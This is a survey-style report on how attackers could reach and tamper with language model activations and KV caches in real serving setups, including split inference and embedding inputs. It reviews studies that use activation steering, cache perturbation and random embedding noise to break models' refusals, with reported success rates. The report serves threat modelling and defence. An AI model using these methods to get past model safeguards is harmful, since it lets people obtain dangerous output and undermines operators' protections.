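# Real-world settings in which attackers could tamper with language model activations

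## What are a model's activations, and who could reach them?

A language model is a program that takes text and computes which text is likely to follow it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of many similar layers stacked together. Each layer takes in lists of numbers and outputs new lists of the same length. A model's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every user and every question. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes for a particular input, and most exist for a fraction of a second.

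Everything a model computes after a given layer depends on that layer's activations, so someone who alters them can change the answer without changing the prompt or the weights. Researchers have done this on models they run themselves. For example, the threat model (what an attacker can reach, knows and wants) in *Amnesia* (2026) gives the attacker the full parameters and the ability to read and edit activations at will. An attacker with that much access hardly needs to edit activations, since they could also retrain the model or rewrite its answers. It is less obvious who else could reach a deployed model's activations with access to only some of its machines or some of the traffic between them.

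### One prompt through a transformer

Suppose a small open model, Qwen3-8B, receives the prompt "The capital of France is". According to Qwen's published configuration file, the model has 36 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, assumed here to be five. Each token's embedding, written h₀, is a vector of 4,096 numbers stored as a row in a table of weights.

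The five vectors then pass through the layers in order. After layer 1 each token has a hidden state h₁, after layer 2 it has h₂, and so on to h₃₆ (h_L in a model with L layers). Each hidden state is 4,096 numbers long. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so a change an attacker makes to h₁₂ carries into h₁₃ and later states unless a layer cancels it.

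For attention, the layer multiplies each token's normalised hidden state by three weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HijackKV*, write the next step in the standard form:

attention(q, K, V) = softmax(q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

K and V hold the keys and values of all tokens so far, d is the length of a key (128 here), and softmax turns the match between the query and each key into positive weights that add up to one. The result is an average of the values using those weights. Altering a key therefore changes how much weight later tokens give to its position, and altering a value changes the information they get from that position. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden state depends only on those tokens. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) uses this property to define its problem.

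After the last layer, one more weight matrix turns the last token's h₃₆ into 151,936 output scores, or logits, one for each entry in the vocabulary. The serving software uses these scores to pick the next token, which should be " Paris".

This pass over the whole prompt is the prefill phase. In the decode phase that follows, the model produces one token per pass. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of every earlier token on each pass, the server stores them in the key–value cache (KV cache) and adds one entry per layer for each new token. *PrefillShare* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a decode step as a function of two inputs, the latest token and the cache. After prefill, the computation depends on the prompt only through the cache, so anyone who rewrites the cache has in effect rewritten the prompt.

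Qwen3-8B has eight key–value heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) per layer, so its key–value cache stores 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 = 73,728 numbers per token, a figure *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) also lists. At two bytes each, they take up 144 KiB per token, compared with 8 KiB for one hidden state. For a model built like Llama 3.1 70B, *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) puts the cache of a single 128K-token request at about 40 GiB.

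### Where the numbers leave the chip

Qwen3-8B needs about 16 GB for its weights, which one accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) can hold. A server that runs the model on one accelerator receives and sends only text. *Parallelism and Scaling*, part of the manual for vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, calls distributing a model "probably unnecessary" when it fits on one GPU.

Operators must split larger models across GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, several GPUs, usually in one machine, each compute a share of every layer and exchange partial results. Under pipeline parallelism, successive groups of layers sit on different machines, and hidden states travel between them. If an operator cut Qwen3-8B after layer 18, five h₁₈ vectors (40 KiB) would cross the cut during prefill, and one (8 KiB) for every token after that. Split inference uses the same kind of cut, but the two sides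 may belong to different owners. *RAC* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement with two cuts. The user's device runs the first and last layers and the cloud runs the middle, so hidden states travel to the cloud and back for every token.

Many large models are also mixtures of experts: they have many alternative feed-forward networks per layer and send each token to a few of them. When the experts sit on different GPUs, token vectors leave the chip and return at every layer. *FastAFD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of arranging this on a 72-GPU rack. One spreads the experts over the GPUs that also do attention, and the other gives the experts their own GPUs. The second was at best 1.17 times as fast as the first. Both constantly move activations between chips, so the choice between them makes little difference to exposure.

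Prefill is limited by computing power and decode by memory, so operators increasingly run them on separate machines (disaggregated serving) and send the cache from one to the other. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) names Mooncake, NVIDIA Dynamo and DeepSeek as systems built this way. Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *fabric-lib* that Perplexity does this in production with one-sided remote writes. The sending machine places data directly in the receiving machine's memory, without the receiver taking part, provided the sender has the right address and access key. Servers may also keep caches in ordinary memory, on disk or in a shared store, and reuse them when another request begins with the same text. According to Li and colleagues, systems that depend on remote or reusable caches don't specify how they isolate one tenant from another.

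vLLM's *Security* guide warns that all communication between nodes, including cache transfers and tensor- and pipeline-parallel data, is insecure unless the operator puts the nodes on an isolated network. The underlying PyTorch component sends messages unencrypted, has no authorisation protocol and accepts connections from anywhere. Its developers chose to omit these protections for speed, assuming that no outsider can reach the network.

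### Reading, writing, choosing, lasting

Reading activations is itself a serious breach. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, for almost all settings of the weights, different prompts give a transformer different final hidden states. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two identical states. Their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from one layer's hidden states by trying candidate tokens at each position in turn until one matches. They suggest that an attacker might get such states from a leaked cache or a shared inference pipeline. But someone who can copy a cache may not be able to change it, so evidence of leaks is not evidence of tampering. *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (2025) formally describes an attack that does change the cache. The attacker replaces a cached key k with k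 + δ, where δ is the perturbation, and leaves the prompt and weights untouched.

Attackers who can write to activations also differ in how much control they have over the resulting values. An attacker who controls a machine in a pipeline can send on any 4,096 numbers. Flipping a memory bit gives much less control. Qwen3-8B stores its numbers in a 16-bit format with 65,536 possible patterns, and a single flip can turn any given pattern into only 16 others. Flipping the lowest bit usually changes the number by less than 1%, while flipping the top exponent bit can scale it by a factor of around 10³⁸. A stray fault flips a bit that nobody chose, and even an attacker who can choose the bit may be unable to write the value they want.

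How long a change lasts depends on which part of the system is altered. If someone alters h₁₂ once, for a single token, that hidden state is gone within moments. But layers 13 to 36 compute the token's keys and values from the altered vector, and these go into the cache, where every later token in the conversation attends to them. If the server reuses the cache for other requests, the change lasts beyond the conversation. Altered weights affect every request until the operator loads a clean copy. During training, a brief change to the activations can have a lasting effect, because each step's activations help determine the update to the weights.

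### Who is in a position to do it

The table gives what each party can reach through the ordinary working of a system, before any break-in.

| Possible attacker | Can normally read | Can normally write |
|---|---|---|
| User of the service | The answer, sometimes token probabilities | Prompt text; embeddings only where the operator allows them |
| Network attacker between machines | Nothing if the link is isolated or encrypted; otherwise the hidden states and caches in transit | The same traffic, if nothing authenticates it |
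| Another machine in the pipeline | Incoming hidden states; weights and cache of its own layers | Outgoing hidden states; cache of its own layers |
| Inference provider | Everything | Everything |
| Author of a serving plugin | Whatever the serving process holds in memory | The same, and the behaviour of the serving code |
| Model publisher | Nothing once the user has downloaded the file | The weights, and any code or computation graph supplied with them |
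| Co-tenant on the same accelerator | Its own data, plus hints from timing | Its own data |
| Training partner | Activations and gradients that reach its machines; the weights it holds | Activations and gradients it sends on, and through them the trained weights |

Users have no write access to the cache, but their text determines what goes into it. Zhang and colleagues exploit services that reuse a passage's cached keys and values even when different text came before it. The attacker submits a common document after a crafted opening, and the next person to submit that document gets keys and values altered by that opening. Prompt embeddings are disabled in NVIDIA's Dynamo unless the operator turns them on, according to its *Prompt Embeddings* page.

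A plugin author has wide access because a plugin is code. vLLM's *Plugin System* page explains that every server process has to load plugins, and vLLM (2025) recommends general plugins to developers as a clean way to override parts of the engine.

A co-tenant has no legitimate access to anyone else's memory. To tamper with it, they would have to rely on hardware faults, such as those caused by Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory. *CacheTrap* (2025) cites an attack called GPUBreach that used Rowhammer to get past memory isolation and gain write access to GPU memory.

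### Five questions for judging a threat

Researchers on adversarial machine learning have long argued about which attacks deserve a defence. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argued that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers on security grounds should give at least one convincing example of where those rules apply. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" attacks and found some that would not have served a real attacker's goals and others that only academics had carried out. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an observation by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using the gradients of a network intrusion detection model to evade it. All three papers concern altered inputs,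 but the same doubts apply to altered activations, where they can be reduced to five questions.

1. Has anyone reached the position in practice? A criminal intrusion counts for most, then a demonstration on a live product, then a laboratory experiment on real hardware. An experiment that grants the position by assumption can show what would follow from it, but gives no evidence that anyone can get there. The "compromised runtimes or misconfigured shared deployments" of *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* are plausible circumstances, which is weaker than an incident.

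2. Can the attacker choose the new values? Someone who can write whole vectors may be able to steer the answer towards a goal. Someone limited to random corruption can mostly hope for nonsense or a crash, which is a nuisance but a different threat.

3. Must the attacker know the weights? Activations make sense only to the weights that produced them. Woo and colleagues gave a fine-tuned model caches from the base model it came from, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems collapsed as the borrowed share grew. Values worked out on a near relative may thus wreck an answer more easily than steer it. There are ways around this. The attacker in *CacheTrap* knows only the architecture and looks for vulnerable cache locations on a public model of the same design, and the one in *HijackKV* lets the victim's own server compute the harmful cache.

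4. Does the same position allow an easier attack, such as changing the prompt or the answer? Often it does. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a hole in vLLM's cache-transfer service through which an attacker could take control of the server. With that much control, editing vectors is a roundabout choice. vLLM also lists an endpoint for updating the model's weights among those that need no key even when the operator has set one. The best reason left for preferring activations is concealment: *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (2025) describes overwriting the cache in mid-conversation, which sends the text off in another direction while the visible prompt stays the same.

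5. Does an ordinary security control close it? Firewalls and private networks keep strangers away from the traffic between machines, and encryption with authentication protects it from those who get in anyway. A secret "salt" on each request stops tenants from sharing cached prefixes. An operator can restrict plugins to a list of trusted ones. If measures like these suffice, the exposure is confined to operators who neglect them, and retraining the model would be an odd way to help those operators. None of them constrains the inference provider, who decides whether to apply them.

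## How much control does changing activations give?

An attacker who has a small model's weights and can change one token's activations without limit can make the model write a hundred or more tokens of exactly the text they want. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measured how this control grows with the number of activations the attacker can change. It is early work on models of 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which are small by present standards, but it gives a formula for the amount of control. Later studies mostly measured how often an altered model answers a request it would normally refuse, which is a looser measure of control.

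### Dictating exact text

Fort had the full weights of every model. For each trial Fort took a context of random tokens and a random target text, then searched for a change to the context's embeddings (h₀) that would make the model continue with that target. The search used the model's gradients, which give the effect on the output of a small change in each number. A trial succeeded only if the model's top-scoring token matched the target at every step. Short targets usually worked and long ones failed, and the length at which half the trials succeeded followed a simple law:

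t_max = κ · f · a / n

- t_max is the number of output tokens the attacker can fix, at a 50% success rate.
- a is the number of token positions whose activations the attacker controls.
- f is the fraction of the numbers at those positions that the attacker can change.
- n is the number of different contexts, each with its own target, on which one and the same perturbation has to work.
- κ, the attack multiplier, is a constant measured for each model. It gives the output tokens fixed per fully controlled position.

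Wider models give the attacker more numbers to change, and κ grows roughly in proportion to the width d. For most models in the Pythia family, d/κ was between about 16 and 25, so fixing one output token required controlling about 16 to 25 numbers. If a model has d = 2,560 and d/κ = 20, then κ is 128, and one controlled position fixes about 128 output tokens, roughly a paragraph. If the attacker can change only half the numbers at that position, the figure drops to 64. If the same change must also work on four different contexts, it drops to 16. The actual Pythia model of this width was slightly harder to control, with a κ of about 105.

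The ratio isn't a universal constant. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5, two Microsoft models of the same size and width, came out at 48 and 26, so something about training seems to matter too. (Fort expected that training against perturbations would also change it, but did not try.)

Ordinary text gives far less control than activations do. On the smallest Pythia model, Fort needed about 8 chosen input tokens to fix one output token, while changing the activations at one position fixed 24. Most of this roughly 200-fold difference comes from the number of options. An input token is one of about 50,000 possibilities, or 16 bits of choice, while a vector of 512 numbers at 16 bits each offers 8,192 bits. Tokens gave more control per bit, since determining one bit of output took about 8 bits of input through tokens and 22 through activations. Fort concluded that forcing all input through a tokenizer is a strong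 defence because it removes most of an attacker's options. The token search was greedy, settling one position at a time, so a better search might have needed fewer than 8 tokens.

Altering a position can also affect tokens far from it. Fort saw no loss of control with up to 100 unrelated tokens between the altered position and the target. With 2,000 tokens in between, one position still determined about 8 output tokens.

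Fort set no limit on the size of the perturbation, and in the main experiments the attacker controlled every position in the context. An attacker limited to small changes would presumably have less control. There is also no evidence here on whether the ratio holds for models hundreds of times larger.

### Getting past refusals

Making a model comply fluently with a request it would normally refuse is more useful to an attacker than controlling its output word for word, which few attackers need. Experimenters usually do this by adding a steering vector, a direction in activation space associated with some behaviour, to the hidden states at a chosen layer while the model runs.

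In *Trojan Activation Attack* (2024, first released in 2023), Wang and Shu built such vectors from the differences between safety-trained and unaligned models. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), Gu, Huang and colleagues altered each layer in turn in 12 open models. *Amnesia* alters the attention values in a single layer, using a vector derived from a few keywords. In *PRISM* (2026), Bonás, Almeida and colleagues recorded whether a model given software tools would use them for a harmful request, rather than what the model wrote.

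In all four studies, the experimenters ran the models themselves and had access to the weights and hidden states. Wang and Shu imagine an attacker who downloads an open model and republishes a compromised version. Gu and colleagues assume full internal access without saying how an attacker would get it, as does *Amnesia*. Bonás and colleagues present their work as an audit of models rather than an attack. The studies therefore measure the damage an alteration could do, but they don't test whether an outsider could make one.

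AdvBench and HarmBench, in the table, are public collections of harmful requests.

| Study | Model | What counted as success | Unaltered | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Shu | Vicuna-7B | No refusal phrase (AdvBench) | 18.1% | 98.3% |
| Wang and Shu | Llama-2-7B-Chat | No refusal phrase (AdvBench) | 24.4% | 51.7% |
| Gu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Another model judged the answer unsafe, at the most vulnerable layer (AdvBench) | Very low | 82% |
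| Gu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Another model judged the answer unsafe, at the most vulnerable layer (AdvBench) | Very low | 74% |
| *Amnesia* | Llama-2-7B-Chat | No refusal phrase (AdvBench) | 34.8% | 86.3% |
| *Amnesia* | Qwen-7B-Chat | No refusal phrase at one or more of four layers (HarmBench) | 45.5% | 64.9% |
| Bonás and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Unsafe run in a simulated environment | 28.5% | 67.5% |

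The rows aren't directly comparable. Two of the studies tested the same unaltered Llama-2 model on AdvBench and got 24% and 35%, presumably because their prompts or lists of refusal phrases differed. Counting every answer without a refusal as a success also overstates how well an attack works, because useless answers count. Wang and Shu noticed that their altered model gave a poor answer when asked for code to write spam emails. On 159 HarmBench requests to Llama-2, *Amnesia* reports a 95.6% success rate based on refusal phrases, counting a request as a success if the attack worked at any of three layers. A separate safety classifier rated 112 of the 159 answers (70%) unsafe at the best single layer. The judge that Gu and colleagues used agreed with human labels 79% of the time.

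The Qwen-7B-Chat figure counts a request as answered if the attack worked at any of the four layers, so the altered model had four chances and the unaltered model had one. When each layer was counted separately, the altered model answered more requests than the unaltered one at only one layer, by three percentage points, and fewer at two.

Still, the effect on the Llama and Vicuna models is too large for scoring to explain. The alteration also leaves other abilities mostly intact. In *Amnesia*, Llama-2's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 46.5% before the alteration and 46.8% after. Bonás and colleagues found that scores on legitimate tool use changed by less than three points. An operator who checked only ordinary performance would probably notice nothing. Stronger alterations are more noticeable. When *Amnesia* raised the strength of the change at one layer by a third, the share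 of requests answered rose from 82% to 96%, but the share ending in endless repetition rose from 1% to 29%.

Someone who can alter a model's activations may sometimes do better by attacking through the prompt. On Llama-2, Wang and Shu compared their activation attack with GCG, which uses the weights to find a string of text to append to the prompt. GCG cut refusals to 16%, while their own attack left them at 48%. The two kinds of attack can also be combined. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that complied with 4% of harmful requests normally and 42% when steered towards a trait called "Self-Awareness". Adding simple prompt attacks raised compliance to 80%.

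Such a vector need not be built for a malicious purpose. *Steering Externalities* (2026) tested benign vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat together with an automated prompt attack called TAP. A vector that makes the model more compliant raised the attack's success rate from 20% to 34%. One that makes the model write in JSON raised it to 26%, a difference of only three of the 50 test questions.

### Why a chosen change beats random noise

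A small change δ to the activations changes any one output score by roughly g · δ, where g is the gradient of that score with respect to the activations. For a δ of a given size, the increase is largest when δ points the same way as g. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of its length along g, and half the time that part points in the opposite direction. A random change would therefore have to be about 64 times as large as one along g to move the score as far, and a change that large would also disturb everything else.

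*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a second reason, estimating that 86–94% of a random perturbation falls in directions that have no effect on the output. The rest shifts many scores inconsistently, and these shifts largely cancel out over the text.

Bonás and colleagues compared random directions with chosen ones in three larger models, applying both at the same layer and strength. The random directions changed the rate of unsafe tool calls by at most 1.63 percentage points. The chosen ones raised it by 76 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 27.5 in Llama-3.1-70B and 3.6 in Ministral-3-14B. But in a control on the Llama model, a direction computed from real activations with the safe and unsafe labels shuffled raised the rate by 46.5 points, more than the correctly labelled direction did. Directions computed from real activations probably have more effect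 than random ones whatever the labels, because they lie in the part of the activation space that the model uses.

Large enough random noise can break refusals too. Gu and colleagues scaled every perturbation to the same mean and spread as the hidden state it altered, so the two vectors had the same length. At the most vulnerable layer, noise of that size succeeded on 41% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 82% for a perturbation chosen with gradients. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 45% and 74%. The gap may be narrower, since two other draws of random noise on the Llama model reached 56% and 65%. If success at any layer counts, noise worked on 96% of requests to the Llama model and 89% of requests to the Qwen model.

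These are enormous perturbations, well outside the range where the small-change argument applies. With milder steering the effect of noise shrinks. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, reported that random directions raised harmful compliance from 0% to 2–27%, a range they lowered to 1–13% in a revised version. (Hardware errors are random as well, but they usually start with a single number and not a whole vector.)

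In all these experiments the prompt already asked for something harmful, so the noise only had to stop the model from refusing. An attacker can't use noise to choose a topic, insert a particular lie or produce a target text the way Fort's perturbations did. To do that, the attacker has to know which direction to push the activations.

### What the attacker has to know

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute gradients. Building a steering vector in principle requires only the hidden states that the model produces for a set of chosen prompts. These hidden states must come from the target model itself, because training doesn't determine which direction in the space represents what. Two models that behave alike can use quite different directions, and they often have different widths. Bonás and colleagues note that for this reason a direction "cannot simply be copied" from a model to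 a larger one in the same family.

A steering direction found in one model can be translated for use in another. Bonás and colleagues ran the same harmless prompts through a small model and a large one, fitted a linear map between the two sets of activations, and used it to convert the small model's direction for the large one. This method produced the results for the three larger models above. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) also uses a learned map of activations to suppress refusals in one model with a vector computed in another. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved steering vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version by aligning their unembeddings, the final weight matrices that turn hidden states into output scores. But the first two methods need the target model's activations,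 and the third needs part of its weights. Bonás and colleagues also had to observe the large model's behavior to set the steering strength.

A compressed copy of the same model is a better substitute. Bonás and colleagues used the answers of a 4-bit copy to decide which prompts counted as unsafe, and the resulting directions worked about as well as those based on the original's answers. The activations still came from the original model. A direction computed entirely on the copy would probably work too, since compression only rounds the weights, but the researchers did not test that.

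Noise is the exception because it doesn't require the model's weights. An attacker who could overwrite whole hidden states could measure their mean and spread, try one layer after another, and keep whatever worked. They would need write access the whole time the model was generating its answer, and they would have to see the results and make many attempts.

Secrecy protects some models more than others. The weights of Llama, Qwen and other open models are public, so anyone can compute a damaging vector on their own and then needs only a way to write it into someone else's running system. An outsider attacking a closed model would first have to steal its weights or observe its hidden states for a long time.

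## Can a user send a service activations instead of text?

Users usually can't send activations to a service. *ThinkTrap* (2025), a study of attacks on language model services, assumes that public interfaces accept only text. Many also accept images or audio, but as ordinary files. The two exceptions are split inference, in which the user's device runs part of the model and uploads hidden states, and some serving programs that accept embeddings in place of a written prompt. In both cases, a user who wants a forbidden answer could upload vectors that no text would produce.

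No one is known to have tested an attack by a malicious user on a split language model, whether in a commercial service or a prototype. The case for this threat is based on how the systems work and on experiments with open models that researchers ran themselves.

### How a device and the cloud share a model

In the simplest layout, the device holds the tokenizer, the embeddings and the first few layers, and it uploads the hidden states they produce. The server runs the remaining layers and returns the result. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) examines how much of the user's text leaks to such a server. *Memory- and Latency-Constrained Inference of Large Language Models via Adaptive Split Computing* (Sung, Palakonda and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for devices with little memory.

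Another layout gives the device the last layers too. In a simplified form of the notation that Yang and colleagues use, the model becomes three functions:

H_up = head(X)
H_down = middle(H_up)
scores = tail(H_down)

In one form of split inference, the user's device computes the model's first and last layers, and the cloud computes only the middle ones. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes such a system, built with Mistral 7B, an open model with 32 layers. A consumer graphics card ran the first two layers and the last two, and a rented data-centre GPU ran the 28 in between. For each new token, the local machine sends one hidden state of 4,096 numbers (8 KB), and the cloud returns another of the same size. The local machine then computes the output scores and picks the next token, so neither the prompt nor the answer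 leaves that machine as text.

Most of these designs are meant to protect the user from the cloud, and their threat models reflect that. *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026) puts users' devices in a "trusted security domain" and assumes that every party follows the protocol. Cunningham also trusts the local machine. The default attacker in *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), a collection of attacks on split models, only reads the traffic at the split. Whether the cloud or the network could tamper with that traffic is a separate question.

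### Why a modified device could upload any vector

Each message in Cunningham's system consists of a short header followed by the hidden states as raw 16-bit numbers. The header gives the shape of the data and a few instructions, such as how far to roll back the KV cache. The format doesn't tie the numbers to any text. A user who controls the device can replace the software that computes them, and the cloud's layers will process any vector of the right length. The user can therefore upload an arbitrary vector without knowing the cloud's weights, although choosing a useful one may require knowing them.

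Someone who can only type text cannot produce most such vectors, because every typed token must come from a fixed vocabulary. Fort's comparison of tokens and activations suggests that an attacker who can choose the vectors has far more control over the output.

A harmless application shows that users can change a model's results through the activations they upload, even when they can't see its weights. In *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing*, Okada and Nishio (2026) added a small trainable component to the user's device. It computes a correction and adds it to the features before they go to the server, while both halves of the original model stay fixed and closed. For users with their own mix of images, accuracy on a standard set of small pictures rose from 88.1% to 93.8%. The model was a small image classifier with no refusals to bypass.

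When the device also runs the last layers, the user has simpler options that don't require an unusual upload. The device picks every token, so a modified device could begin the answer with words of agreement and let the cloud continue from there. It could also alter the hidden states it receives from the cloud before running the final layers on them.

### Serving programs that accept embeddings

Sending prompt embeddings splits the model at the earliest possible point. The user's side looks up h₀ for each token, and the server runs every layer. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains that the vectors need not correspond to any token in the vocabulary. Operators must enable the feature, and vLLM tells them to do so only for trusted users because embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the engine. vLLM's *Multimodal Inputs* gives the same warning about a separate switch for precomputed image,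 video and audio embeddings.

Other vendors have built on this feature. NVIDIA supports prompt embeddings in NIM, its packaged model servers, and presents them as a way to keep confidential text off the server. NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal* describes a broader switch in Dynamo, which must be on for the software to accept images or any other media. AWS Neuron's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* covers the feature on Amazon's own AI chips.

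| Software | What it can accept besides text | By default |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Prompt embeddings | Off |
| vLLM | Precomputed image, video and audio embeddings | Off |
| NVIDIA NIM | Prompt embeddings, with vLLM as the engine | Off |
| NVIDIA Dynamo | Prompt embeddings | Off |
| NVIDIA Dynamo with vLLM | Images and other media, as files or embeddings | Off |
| AWS Neuron | Prompt embeddings | Off |
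| vLLM | LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights) loaded while the server runs | Off |

Dynamo can also run on TensorRT-LLM, another serving engine. NVIDIA's *TensorRT-LLM Multimodal* describes requests that contain the path to a file of precomputed image embeddings.

Ordinary image uploads already give users more freedom than text to choose the vectors a model receives. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) explains that an attacker who has worked out a harmful vector for a text-only model must replace it with the nearest existing token, which may spoil the effect. Image embeddings don't have to match existing tokens. An attacker who uploads a normal picture is still limited to vectors that the operator's encoder can produce from some picture, but submitting precomputed embeddings removes that limit too.

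Retrieval systems, which look up documents and add them to the prompt, could insert the documents as vectors instead of text. AWS Neuron mentions retrieval pipelines as one possible source of prompt embeddings, but this is weak evidence of how common the practice is. If the operator encodes the documents, someone who submits one controls only its words, but if the operator accepts encodings made by others, they could submit arbitrary vectors.

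An operator could also let customers steer a model by choosing a direction in its hidden states and a strength. This gives customers less access than uploading their own vectors, because the operator can decide which directions to offer and limit how strongly customers apply them. Directions that look harmless could still be unsafe. *Steering Externalities* found that a vector for greater compliance made a prompt attack more successful. LoRA adapters can serve a similar purpose, but they change the model's behaviour less precisely, through additional weights. vLLM warns operators not to let untrusted clients load them.

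### Prototypes and products

The split language models described above are research systems. Cunningham calls the approach "deployable today", but splitting slows the model down. Over an internet connection with a delay of about 80 milliseconds, the split Mistral 7B produced around nine tokens per second using a technique that guesses several tokens ahead. The same local graphics card ran the whole model at about 39 tokens per second. Without the guessing technique, network trips took 64% of the time per token. Splitting makes more sense for a model that doesn't fit on the device. Yang and colleagues used compression to cut the average wait for the first token by a factor of 1.24 to 2.72, depending on the model and the connection.

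Embedding inputs are closer to commercial use. Protopia AI, a privacy company, sells software that runs on the customer's side and turns prompts into altered embeddings before they reach a shared server. Its listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace, *Nvidia Nemotron-3-Super-120B-FP8 Stained Glass Enabled*, offers a matching model server that accepts these embeddings as well as plain text. The server package is free apart from infrastructure costs, but the company charges $250,000 a year for one running copy of the customer-side software. An attacker with access to the server wouldn't need that software, because the server accepts embeddings in vLLM's standard format.

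Someone who deploys the marketplace package is both operator and user, so has little reason to attack it. A shared service is a better example of the threat. *Running Sensitive Workloads on Rafay Token Factory with Protopia AI's Inference Privacy Layer* (Rafay, 2026) describes a design in which a cloud provider offers one embedding-enabled server to many paying customers. This is a vendor's blueprint, and it names no customers who use it.

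The models Rafay lists, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Nemotron, are all open. A user who wants forbidden output from an open model can download it and remove its refusals in private. Attacking the hosted copy would mainly save the cost of hardware, which is considerable for a model of 120 billion parameters. An attacker would gain more from a closed model, but to offer split inference, its owner would have to put the first layers on every customer's device. Okada and Nishio note that companies protect closed models by shipping them as locked software or inside special chips. These protections might slow down an attacker who wants to modify the device, but they would also weaken the business case for split inference.

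### What the attacker can learn without the cloud's weights

With an open model, the attacker can compute a harmful vector on a private copy and upload it. *LLM-Attack Suite* likewise assumes by default that its eavesdropper has the published version of the device's layers. If the operator has fine-tuned the model, the private copy would be less accurate but might still be useful. According to *NeuroStrike* (2025), companies often build proprietary services on open models, and the neurons involved in refusals behave similarly in both. That study used the open models to craft text prompts, so it is only indirect evidence that vectors would transfer.

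An attacker can also learn from the service's replies. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) describes earlier methods that search for an effective continuous prompt by trial and error, without gradients, and then convert it into the nearest tokens. *ThinkTrap* made the same conversion using a public model's embedding table, because the target's table was secret. If a service accepted vectors, the attacker could skip this step.

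The layout with local last layers reveals much more. For any prompt the user chooses, the device computes the hidden states at the first cut and receives those at the second. From these, the user could build a steering vector for either cut without seeing any of the weights in the cloud. However, the user could add the vector only at those two cuts, and the effect of steering varies greatly from layer to layer.

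The attacker may not need to learn anything so specific. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the embeddings of harmful requests and tried again with fresh noise whenever the model refused. They tested 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, on six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Every model eventually gave an unsafe answer to every request. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 8% of the requests without noise. With noise, getting an unsafe answer from it took 1.8 tries on average and never more than 16.

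The perfect score makes the method look somewhat stronger than it is. Two of the six models answered at least 97% of the requests without any noise. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, seven requests took more than 20 tries, and up to 160, but Dubey and colleagues gave the competing attacks only 20. Within 20 tries, noise got that model to answer 93% of the requests, slightly fewer than three of the competing attacks did. The researchers checked by hand every answer labelled unsafe, but they counted partial answers as successes. Most of the requests they list as succeeding with noise alone asked for professional advice, such as a treatment plan for schizophrenia or a bot that recommends stocks.

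Even so, this is the most relevant experiment for an embedding interface, because the attack needs no gradients and none of the weights inside the layers. The attacker must find a suitable noise level for each model by trying several on a few requests. To use the attack through a service like NIM, they would also need the embedding table, since they would have to send finished vectors. Dubey and colleagues ran the models with their own software on a rented GPU, so they did not test whether a real service would detect or limit the repeated attempts.

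Uploading hidden states from deeper in the model might give more control than uploading embeddings. *Depth Charge* (2026) argues that attacks tend to be more effective the deeper they act, because safety training affects only a limited depth. The pattern is less clear in the comparison by Dubey and colleagues, where the method seems to matter at least as much as the depth. An attack that appended specially computed embeddings succeeded on 81% of requests on average. Of the attacks on hidden states, one that blended those of harmful and harmless requests succeeded on 61%, and one that removed a refusal direction succeeded on 94%.

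### Could the service filter the uploads or the answers?

Many operators screen prompts with a text filter, which can't check an uploaded vector. NVIDIA's Dynamo checks the encoding and size of prompt embeddings and then skips the tokenizer. vLLM limits each uploaded embedding to 2 GiB of memory by default, because a file of a few hundred bytes can otherwise expand to hundreds of gigabytes. These checks protect the server from crashing but don't examine what the vectors mean.

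The operator could reject vectors with unusually large values, but normal hidden states contain them too. In Llama-2 13B, Sung and colleagues found that about 0.0005% of the values passed between the two parts exceeded 100, and that capping them changed the model's accuracy substantially. A strict limit would therefore harm honest users, and attacks that use only ordinary-sized values would still pass a loose one.

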